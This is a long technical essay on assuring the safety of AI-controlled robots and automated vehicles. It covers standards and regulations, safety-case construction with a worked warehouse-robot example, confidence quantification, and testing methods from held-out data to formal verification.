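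ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It covers how to turn a vehicle-level safety requirement into requirements on a model and its data, how to manage data sets, and how to analyse and monitor the model's errors. For instance, "detect pedestrians" becomes a set of requirements covering distances, lighting, postures and tolerable miss rates. Each requirement needs data, and the developer still has to choose and defend the miss rates.

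Outside road vehicles, the nearest counterpart is TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024). It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers design one, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It also sorts AI technology by whether existing functional safety methods can cover it fully, partly or not at all. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. Its apparent successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification whose first part is titled "Requirements". It is still in preparation, and the committee vote on the third part, which contains worked examples, closed in April 2026.

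The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, states more explicitly which functions need which performance level, and it adds cybersecurity. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, the second part also absorbs an earlier specification on how much force and pressure a robot may exert on a person, and replaces "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new wording is useful because the same arm is more dangerous with a knife than with a soft gripper. But according to Melchior, ISO 10218 has no criteria specific to AI.

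Existing standards give even less guidance on legged robots. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply in factories. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft and limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean completion in 2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. The trade site Robot Today reports that China is the only country with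 a complete national standard for humanoids.

### How safe the whole machine has to be

Integrity levels limit how often a safety function may fail, but they do not specify how well a driverless car must drive when everything works. For that, regulators have mostly used comparisons with human drivers.

The new UN rules require a driverless vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has nearly the same wording. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objected in comments to NHTSA that a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria for judging equivalence. The British government's earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful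 and competent driving, so its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes to judge behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority has suggested a more concrete standard for lane-keeping systems, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Proposed UN guidance lets manufacturers choose how to apply the concept of a careful driver. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a "general concept", manufacturers should explain how they apply it, and no approach is presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with quite different imaginary drivers.

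In particular situations, a regulator can supply a measure. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a driverless vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment is more than

*v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

where *v* is the difference in speed, *β* the maximum braking (6 m/s² for seated, belted passengers), *ρ* the delay before braking begins (0.1 seconds) and *τ* the time to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a difference of 60 km/h this gives 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. No human driver starts braking within a tenth of a second, so here the test is stricter than the careful driver. It is also something an engineer can check on a track, but it covers only one kind of event.

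The EU judges whether a vehicle is "free of unreasonable risk" by comparing it with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", so this target still depends on the careful-driver standard. Nolte and colleagues found the same wording in an older UN regulation on lane keeping. A footnote in the EU regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis driving ten hours a day would accumulate about 5.5 million hours a year, so this figure would allow roughly one death every two years. The manufacturer may use another metric if it can justify the choice. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) wanted the law to require better safety than current accident data show, and wanted those data to be recent and local. It argued that old national averages could make a parking system look acceptable when it is worse than the drivers it replaces.

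In the United States, regulators mostly apply "unreasonable risk" when they look for defects. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city full of robotaxis that all drive like an average 18-year-old. Nobody could point to a specific defect that would justify a recall, yet the roads might be more dangerous than they are now. This objection is strong against the American usage but weaker in the EU, where comparing such a fleet with a careful driver would reveal the problem if the data were good enough.

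The easiest target to explain is *positive risk balance*, which requires driverless cars to cause less total harm per mile than human drivers. Koopman accepts it as a minimum but uses another thought experiment to show that it isn't enough. Suppose an all-driverless fleet cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim was a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that had run a red light. Few people would accept this, even though total harm would be much lower.

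Crash data also take time to accumulate. The British consultation cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. That is strong evidence on injuries, but American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so the same distance could provide almost no evidence about deaths. The British government has declined to set a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small for statistically sound conclusions and crash figures arrive after the decision to authorise. It would assess how vehicles behave before authorising them, then monitor outcomes every year. This order is reasonable, but it means the first passengers and pedestrians rely on examiners' judgement.

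Koopman proposes that a vehicle should meet several conditions at once, including no increase in overall harm, no shift of risk onto vulnerable people, defensive driving and respect for road rules. Koopman and Widen add ethical and equity concerns. Under this approach, a vehicle with a good average safety record would still fail if it endangered cyclists. However, someone must set a threshold for every condition, and several conditions, like the careful driver standard, lack a measure.

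No careful-driver rule applies in the warehouse. Burton and McDermid mention a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. The picking robot would be compared with the manually driven trucks in the same aisles, provided the company has kept decent accident records.

### Dividing the robot's work

Nobody can give the vision model a PL d rating, so the developer has good reason to keep it out of functions that need one. TR 5469 describes this arrangement, in which a conventional safety function guards AI-controlled equipment. The learned model finds goods, recognises people at a distance and plans a considerate route, while the safety-rated laser scanner and its conventional controller handle the protective stop.

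With the scanner in place, a missed person usually leads to an abrupt stop. If the model misses one person in a thousand, the fleet's 10,000 daily passes produce about ten such stops a day, which the warehouse could probably tolerate. Without the scanner, the tolerable rate was one in ten million, so sharing the work with the scanner allows the model to miss people ten thousand times as often. A miss rate of one in ten would still be too high, because it would cause a thousand abrupt stops a day. Some of these would throw goods off the robot, and staff might be tempted to disable the scanner.

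This relief depends on the scanner being independent of the learned software. If the planner can choose the protective zone, as in the docking example, it performs part of the safety function and the calculation fails. The calculation also fails if both systems take their speed from one unrated sensor. The brakes, the controller and the wiring also count towards PL d, because a dangerous failure in any of them disables the stop, as a scanner failure would.

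The arm needs safeguards beyond the floor-level scanner. While the robot drives, the arm can stay folded within the outline of the base, and a safety-rated switch can block the drive motors whenever the arm is unfolded. While the robot picks, the base can stand still, and the scanner can stop the arm when someone walks within reach. Someone on the far side of an open rack could still put a hand through the shelf, where the scanner cannot detect it, so the developer needs either a mesh panel at the back of the rack or conventional limits on the arm's speed and force.

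Dropped goods are harder to address, because the learned model chooses the grip and a scanner cannot detect a bad grip. A conventional controller can weigh each item and prevent heavy ones from being lifted above knee height. For lighter items, the developer has to estimate how often the model drops them and how badly they could hurt someone, then decide whether that risk is acceptable.

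## Building the safety case

Once each hazard has a target, the developer has to show that the finished machine meets it and set out the reasoning so that a sceptical reader can check it. Test reports alone are not enough, because the reader also has to know why the results apply to the machine in use. For example, if the warehouse robot stopped within its protective zone in sixty tests, the reader still needs to know why the zone is long enough and whether the test load and floor matched those in the warehouse.

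### The parts of the argument

A *claim* is a true-or-false statement, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person who enters its protective zone". *Evidence* is the test result, analysis or record that supports the claim. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a bridge from what is known or assumed to the claim. Writers tend to leave out the argument because it seems obvious to them. Sixty braking tests support the claim only if the robot carried its heaviest load during them, and the argument has to state that it did.

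A claim also needs a *context*, the conditions in which it should hold, such as the operational design domain (ODD). If the robot moves to a site with wet floors, it has left the context and the claim no longer applies. An *assumption* is something the developer takes as true without proving it, for example that staff keep pallets behind a painted line at the aisle corners. If staff ignore the line, the claim may be false even though the robot is still within the context.

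Many developers draw all this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly set out in detail in a 1998 doctoral thesis. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting the goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds evidence. Context goes in a box with rounded ends, and an assumption in an oval marked "A". Arrows with solid heads lead from each goal to its support, while arrows with hollow heads lead to context and assumptions. A small diamond under a goal means it has no support yet.

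Drawing the argument can expose a missing step. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) works through a case for automated trucks that are not permitted to drive in heavy snow. The top goal is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. A general template supplied two subgoals, that the truck measures the conditions correctly and that it recognises when they are outside the permitted range. A truck could meet both subgoals and still drive on through the snow, so Loba and colleagues add a third, that recognising the snow triggers a manoeuvre to a safe stop.

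The notation is much less helpful for checking the content, so a tidy diagram can contain a very weak argument. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that GSN gives little guidance on judging whether evidence is sufficient.

### A fragment for the warehouse robot

This fragment covers only the picking robot's moving base, and its test results are invented. A full safety case would also cover the arm, dropped goods, charging and maintenance.

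The top claim is that the base poses an acceptably low risk to people in the picking aisles. The context is dry, level floors, a top speed of 1.2 m/s and trained adult staff. The developer assumes that staff keep pallets behind the painted line, which gives the scanner a clear view of its whole protective zone. The strategy is to argue that the protective stop works, then address the contacts it cannot prevent.

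| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When someone enters the protective zone, the scanner and controller cut the drive power, with the reliability of performance level d | Failure-rate calculation for the whole circuit; tests with deliberately broken wires and a blocked scanner |
| The robot then stops within the 0.95-metre zone | Sixty stops from full speed, fully loaded, on the warehouse floor; longest distance 0.79 metres |
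| The learned software cannot shorten the zone or disable the stop | Wiring and interface review; tests in which the planner wrongly reports that the robot is docking |
| Contacts that the stop cannot prevent are no more frequent or severe than those with the manually driven trucks | Truck accident records; a supervised trial; measurements of contact force |

A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. Here, an assessor notices that all sixty stops used new brakes. If wear reduced the deceleration from 1.6 to 1.0 m/s², the robot would still cover 0.30 metres before it started braking, but its braking distance would grow from 0.45 to 0.72 metres. The total stopping distance would be 1.02 metres even without a margin, so the robot would still be moving at about 0.37 m/s when it hit a person standing at the edge of the zone.

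The developer lengthens the zone to 1.25 metres to restore the margin, and repeats the sixty stops with brakes worn to the limit. A braking test at the start of each shift takes the robot out of service if the deceleration falls below 1.0 m/s². The case now needs a subclaim that this test catches weak brakes, and someone has to repaint the line at the corners because the scanner needs a longer clear view. Changing one claim often affects an assumption elsewhere, and a written structure makes that assumption easier to find.

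Another defeater remains open, because all these distances assume that the person stands still. The robot takes 1.45 seconds to stop with worn brakes, and someone walking towards it at 1.2 m/s covers 1.7 metres in that time. The developer can lengthen the zone again, or find evidence that people stop walking when they see the robot coming. Until then, the safety case should mark the fourth subclaim as unproven.

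### What the main frameworks require

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020 by the American organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the case must address but lets developers decide how, with no prescribed set of tests and no pass mark. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, developers may skip topics that do not apply to their vehicle and should add any that its design requires. Most teams are expected to use UL 4600 as an umbrella over other standards, such as ISO 26262, which covers faults.

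This flexibility lets UL 4600 cover designs that nobody had thought of when it was written. But conformance gives outsiders limited information. The standard requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company and whose main task is to audit whether the case is complete and traceable. The developer does not have to make the case public. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it conforms without disclosing what risk it decided to accept.

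ISO/TS 5083:2025 is closer to an engineering process than UL 4600 is. It covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes its contents as system-level principles, risk criteria, validation metrics, monitoring after release and cybersecurity. The safety case in ISO/TS 5083 concerns a specific feature in a specific environment, so a case for motorway driving would not carry over to city streets. The paper recommends using ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600 together. That seems sensible, since UL 4600 is better for checking whether the developer has forgotten something and ISO/TS 5083 for organising the work needed to find out.

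UN Regulation No. 185 makes a safety case a condition of approval. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says the draft of the sister text, GTR No. 26, requires manufacturers to submit claims, arguments and supporting evidence, among other things. Some of that draft's driving requirements are worded as absolutes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". But Sidley found no quantitative performance limits, so the manufacturer has to argue what counts as sufficient proof.

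No. 185 is more specific about testing. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph requiring the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations the vehicle will meet, including those at the edges of the ODD. Assessors must consider simulation, track and road tests together, and can reject a case whose tests leave out foreseeable conditions. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that "miles driven is not evidence". This goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which accept road driving as one of three sources of evidence, although a mileage total alone would not satisfy them.

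No numerical threshold yet defines "reasonable" coverage, and two approval authorities may well set different ones. Official guidance should help, but the UN forum will not consider adopting it until March 2027, some weeks after the regulation is due to take effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In September 2026 Britain submitted a list of inconsistencies in No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs archive), including requirements with no provision for assessing them and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. The UN working group has listed revisions to the safety-case provisions for its next phase.

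The United States may produce its own guidance on safety cases. NHTSA opened a docket on 31 July 2026 to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the safety case is one of the possible chapters. Comments are due by 31 July 2027.

### Arguing about a learned component

A neural network has no written design to trace, and none of these frameworks removes that difficulty. The best-known method for building a safety case for one is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages, and each stage's output fills in part of a ready-made GSN pattern.

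For example, with a laser scanner guarding the aisle, the warehouse robot's vision model could miss one person in a thousand passes without causing more abrupt stops than the warehouse can tolerate.

1. *Scope.* State what the robot needs from the model and what protects people when the model is wrong.
2. *Requirements.* Turn the need into something measurable, such as detecting a person within four metres, standing, crouching or half-hidden, in at least 999 passes out of 1,000. Add requirements for dim light and a dirty lens.
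3. *Data.* Specify what the images must contain, then show that they are relevant to this warehouse, complete, accurately labelled and balanced.
4. *Training.* Record why the team chose this type of model and these settings, and test the candidates on data set aside for the purpose.
5. *Verification.* Test the chosen model on further data that the training team has not seen.
6. *Integration.* Install the model on the robot's own camera and computer, check it there, and show that the rest of the system tolerates its remaining errors.

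For the fifth stage, about 3,000 passes without a miss would support the one-in-a-thousand claim with 95% confidence, and the fleet makes that many in under a third of a day. But if only three of those passes involve someone in a reflective rain cape, the result provides almost no evidence about detecting people in capes, which is why the third stage matters so much. The sixth stage catches a different mistake, because a laboratory test may count errors per image, while the robot sees each person in dozens of similar images and tends to miss the same person in all of them.

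AMLAS identifies where an argument needs support, but the developer must still choose and defend the four metres and the 999 passes. AMLAS covers only the learned component, while the University of York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. Like AMLAS, SACE provides a process and a set of safety case patterns.

Lee and colleagues doubt that traditional safety-case logic alone is enough for modern AI. They write mainly about generative and agentic systems, whose developers discover capabilities only after training and whose owners may depend on a supplier that updates the model without notice. Such updates are not a problem for a frozen vision model, but they are for a robot that takes instructions through a supplier's large language model. The robot's developer would need a contract that fixes the model version or a way to detect changes.

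A safety case is harder still to build for an *end-to-end* system, in which a single model performs the whole driving task from perception to decision. Such a system may have no separate output meaning "pedestrian detected" to which a developer could attach a requirement. The developer can still set requirements for how the car behaves near pedestrians, but it is much harder to argue that a car that behaved well in the tests will behave well elsewhere. After a crash, investigators may be unable to find the cause. Japan raised end-to-end systems in the UN working group in October 2026, and proposes to identify these problems first and then consider whether such systems need their own rules.

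### How much confidence the case deserves

A reader can find every step of a safety case plausible and still doubt its top claim. If the top claim depends on four subclaims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. In practice, subclaims are rarely independent, and nobody has measured their probabilities.

Many assessors express confidence in words, supported by a list of defeaters and the status of each. Some methods turn the list into a score, such as seven defeaters eliminated out of ten. The score is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the remaining three are trivial or fatal to the case. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for each claim and revise it as evidence arrives.

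*Subjective logic* separates disbelief from ignorance. An opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, the usual formulas are

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2),  *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2),  *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

An untested detector has an uncertainty of 1, while one that succeeded 500 times and failed 500 times has an uncertainty of 0.002. A single probability of success might be 50% for both, although the untested detector may be excellent and the tested one is known to be bad.

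Numerical estimates of confidence in a safety case should be treated with caution. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined a dozen proposals for quantifying confidence and found plausible arguments for which the methods gave untrustworthy answers. Such calculations can combine opinions consistently, but they don't account for hazards missing from the argument.

### Updating confidence during operation

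Confidence in a safety argument can go out of date after release. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes a way to revise it while the machine is operating. The method attaches a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a claim in the argument. The system counts how often recent measurements met the threshold, converts those counts into a subjective logic opinion, and uses it to update the opinion about the claim.

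The update has two steps. The first merges the old and new evidence, which is equivalent to adding up the counts. The second penalizes violations by moving some of the belief into disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the recent measurements. Herd and Heinemann add this second step, which ordinary Bayesian counting lacks, because they consider a violation an urgent warning and the absence of violations only weak reassurance.

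Suppose a claim starts with 18 good observations and no bad ones, which gives a belief of 0.90. The next ten camera frames include two violations. Merging the counts gives 26 good and 2 bad, and a belief of 0.87. The ten recent frames alone give a disbelief of 2/12, or about 0.17, so the second step moves a sixth of the belief into disbelief, leaving 0.72. It then takes six batches of ten clean frames to bring the belief back above 0.90.

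Herd and Heinemann tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a system that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. Before the simulation, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66%. These counts gave a belief of 0.9558 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008, which they increased because the quality of the data set was in doubt. During the simulated drive, a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.

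In one scenario, some cones apparently hid others and the detector missed several. Belief in the claim dropped, then recovered slowly, ending lower than it began but with less uncertainty. Belief rose during a stretch without violations. A short night-time drive left considerable uncertainty because it produced too few observations. The method behaved as its designers intended, but the simulation did not test whether lower belief predicts accidents.

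The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road lacks. A real car cannot count the cones it has missed unless another sensor or a later review finds them. The threshold was also lenient, since a frame counted as a success even if the detector missed four cones out of ten. The method treats successive batches of frames as independent, although a badly placed cone can cause errors in several in a row. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax that assumption.

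A long good record would also make the score slower to recover after a violation, which few people would expect. If the claim in the example had started with 9,998 good observations instead of 18, the same two violations would still have cut the belief to 0.83. Returning to 0.90 would then take 671 clean batches instead of six, because each batch is small relative to the accumulated total. An operator might accept the slower recovery for the sake of caution.

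### Confirmation bias and paper compliance

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct, a danger present in the design for decades that a careful safety case should have caught. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and the work became largely a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems handed the case over, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

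Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not. Leveson thinks safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. The criticism seems particularly relevant to learned software, because a developer can run millions of simulated miles and has wide freedom to choose which ones to present.

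Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. Looking for defeaters serves a similar purpose, because someone has the job of attacking each claim. Herd and Heinemann describe a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which analysts also list the challenges to a claim that could arise while the system runs, and decide what measurement would reveal each one. Looking for defeaters addresses Leveson's criticism well if the person doing it has the time and independence to find serious ones, but a team that writes its own defeaters the week before release will probably choose ones it can resolve.

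Loba and colleagues want developers to start the safety argument before the design is fixed. They say car makers often assemble it at the end from whatever documents the ISO 26262 process has produced, although the standard allows earlier iterations. The evidence already collected then shapes the argument, and they cite the Nimrod review as an example of the possible consequences. They build on Kelly's three stages: a preliminary case after the requirements, an interim one after the initial design, and an operational one before use. In the warehouse, a developer who wrote down "the learned software cannot shorten the zone" at the preliminary stage would see that the route planner must not select the zone. Correcting the design then would only require changing a drawing, but after fifty robots have been built, it could mean rewiring all of them.

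Loba and colleagues say a good argument is also worth writing because it helps managers avoid personal and company liability after an accident. That may persuade a company to pay for the work. But authors who expect a court to read their document have a reason to leave out their doubts, which are what an assessor most needs to see.

Live measurements are harder to explain away. For the trucks that are not allowed to drive in heavy snow, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often the system fails to recognise heavy snow and how often a triggered safe-stop manoeuvre ends in a safe stop. A bad result should lead to an investigation, then perhaps to better sensors or a narrower ODD. It may also lead only to a new threshold, which they expect to happen in early commercial service, when the initial thresholds are partly guesswork. Changing the threshold is sometimes the right response, but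 it can easily let confirmation bias back in, so someone outside the product team should have to approve any change that makes a threshold less strict.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and reported leaks of oil and gas later fell. But the government had also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and changed other rules, so the fall cannot be credited to safety cases alone. In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and set out the evidence for and against each, much of it from professional experience. A controlled trial would probably be hard to fund, because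 several teams would have to build comparable machines with and without a safety case, then operate them long enough to compare rare accidents.

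## Producing test evidence

Engineers can produce evidence for a safety case in many ways, from scoring a model on stored images to counting a driverless fleet's crashes, and each way can make a machine look safer than it is. Developers usually start with tests that cannot hurt anyone and put the machine among people last. They therefore get the most realistic evidence after someone has decided that the machine is safe enough to operate around people.

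### Tests on stored data

The cheapest way to test a learned component is to run it on *held-out* data, which its developers kept out of training, and count its errors. For the warehouse robot's vision model, this data would be recordings of people in aisles. The test is repeatable and can compare two versions of a model in an afternoon.

A test score becomes less trustworthy each time a team uses it to choose a model. Suppose engineers test 100 versions on the same 1,000 recorded passes, and every version has a true miss rate of 1%, with errors that differ only by chance. A typical version will miss ten people, but the luckiest will miss about three. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the reported miss rate will be about 0.3% instead of 1%. Teams following AMLAS avoid this by verifying the chosen model on fresh data.

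Recordings also don't change in response to the model's output. On a working robot, a small steering error changes the next camera image, and errors can build up.

### Scenarios and coverage

Engineers therefore also test the whole machine in scenarios. A scenario describes how a situation unfolds over time, such as a person stepping out from behind a rack. Engineers first describe it in words, then give each quantity a range (the person appears 0.5 to 4 metres ahead, walking at up to 2 m/s), and finally pick exact values for each run.

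The number of possible test runs grows quickly with the number of conditions. If six conditions matter in the warehouse, such as light, load and clothing, and each has five possible values, testing every combination takes 5⁶ = 15,625 runs. A well-chosen set of 25 runs can include every pair of values from different conditions, which is enough to expose many failures that occur only when two conditions coincide. It would probably miss a failure that occurs only when three coincide, such as a reflective cape in dim light seen through a dirty lens.

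A count of combinations also ignores how often each one occurs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats operating conditions as a distribution of scenarios instead of a list. Suppose the robot fails in one in 10,000 passes through bright aisles and one in 100 through dim ones. If 5% of passes are through dim aisles, the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, and dim aisles account for more than 80% of failures.

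Under the UN rules for driverless vehicles, the assessor also runs confirmatory tests. In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that bases the choice of scenarios on the driving feature, its ODD and the safety case. This stops a developer from presenting only convenient scenarios. But an assessor who relies heavily on the developer's safety case may overlook the same things the developer did.

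### Simulation and its credibility

A developer can repeat a dangerous scenario thousands of times in simulation and vary one detail at a time, but the results are only as good as the simulator. Braking on a dry floor is easy to simulate well, while the image from a dirty lens or a startled pedestrian's reaction is much harder.

The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test methods are credible. According to Connected Automated Driving, this applies to track tests, road tests and the simulation toolchain. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers five properties of a toolchain: its capabilities, how accurately it reproduces real data, the soundness of its data and algorithms, the skill its users need, and its suitability for the ODD. The UN rules for driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, have an annex on the same subject.

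The developer of the warehouse robot could run the same sixty braking tests in the simulator and on the floor. If the simulated robot's stopping distance is 5 centimetres shorter on average, the developer can correct the brake model or add the difference as a margin. The developer could then recreate 500 real passes in simulation. If the vision model misses two simulated people but nine real ones, the simulated images are too clean. In that case, the simulator could support claims about stopping distance but not about detecting people, and neither comparison would justify using the simulator for wet floors.

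Nobody has settled how closely a simulator must match reality. The UN's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers credibility frameworks for simulators. But participants in a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing of vehicles in general had yet to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility when France reported on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

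### A safety benchmark for robots

Most published tests of learned robot software run in simulation and score only whether the robot finished its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how the robot carried out the task. It tests 24 vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The tests use two existing simulators: LIBERO, in which an arm handles objects on a table, and RoboCasa-365, in which a mobile robot works in a kitchen.

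Each run had to stay within up to eight limits. These included 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for objects that were not part of the task, and 15 degrees of tilt for a carried object. A limit applied only where it made sense, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. For most limits, the benchmark scores the severity of a violation as

*d* = min(1, (*x* − *L*)/(*S* − *L*))

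where *x* is the measured value, *L* the limit and *S* a severe value, set at twice the limit. A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 300 newtons scores 0.5. Each run receives the score of its worst violation, or zero if there was none.

| Model | Simulator | Tasks completed | Runs with no violation | Completed with a violation | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
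| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 |
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 0.255 |
| π0 | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 12.3% | 0.318 |

VLA-Adapter had the best safety record on LIBERO but still broke a limit in 18% of its runs. On the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed almost twice as many as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 but was no safer, so a buyer could not have judged their relative safety from completion rates alone.

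These percentages depend on the limits Fan and colleagues set. In one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a limit. Either the task requires firm contact or the limit is too strict. Moderate changes to the limits mostly left the ranking of the models unchanged, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The simulator also smooths out brief peaks in force. In a small trial with a real arm, which checked only two kinds of limit, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

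Fan and colleagues also used the benchmark to train a model on pairs of successful runs, one safe and one unsafe. The share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. But a developer who trains on a benchmark's limits needs another test to show that the robot is safe in ways those limits don't cover.

The scenes contained no people, so none of these scores estimates the risk of injury. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) comes closer because its tests of eight models include moving around human hands. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested whether general vision-language models could recognise a robot's actual or imminent collisions. The best of three models scored 56%, where a perfect classifier would score 100%. A developer should not rely on such a model as the only means of detecting contact.

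### Track tests and deliberate faults

Tests on a track or an empty warehouse floor use real brakes and sensors, with real delays, and a dummy in place of a person. But each run takes time, so engineers can try only a few situations, usually in good conditions. A foam dummy may also be easier or harder to detect than a person.

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as a cut wire, a frozen camera image or a delayed message, and check whether the machine detects it and reacts in time. If they delay the warehouse robot's sensing by an extra 0.25 seconds at full speed, the robot travels another 0.30 metres before braking, so its stopping distance with margin grows from 0.95 to 1.25 metres. The robot should detect the delay and slow down. Engineers can also simulate an error by the learned software, for example by deleting a person from the vision model's output for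 half a second to check that the laser scanner still stops the robot.

Fault injection provides the most direct evidence that a safeguard works, since normal operation may go for years without the fault. But the results cover only the faults that someone thought to inject, and engineers tend to inject them one at a time. This can miss faults that are dangerous only in combination, as a dirty scanner window and a delayed message may be.

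### Formal verification

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour in every case within stated limits, including cases nobody thought to test. In a well-known 2017 result, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford applied their proof tool, Reluplex, to 45 neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, and recommends one of five manoeuvres. It has 300 artificial neurons in its hidden layers and about 13,000 weights.

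The tool proved, for example, that one network always recommends a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For another required property, it found a counterexample that random testing could easily have missed. Some proofs took more than a day of computing.

Later tools can handle networks with millions of weights, but they mostly check a narrower property, whether small changes to a particular image would change the network's output. OpenVLA-7B, one of the models in the robot benchmark, has about seven billion weights, roughly 500,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Properties are also harder to write when the inputs are pixels. The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, though the sensors still have to measure these correctly.

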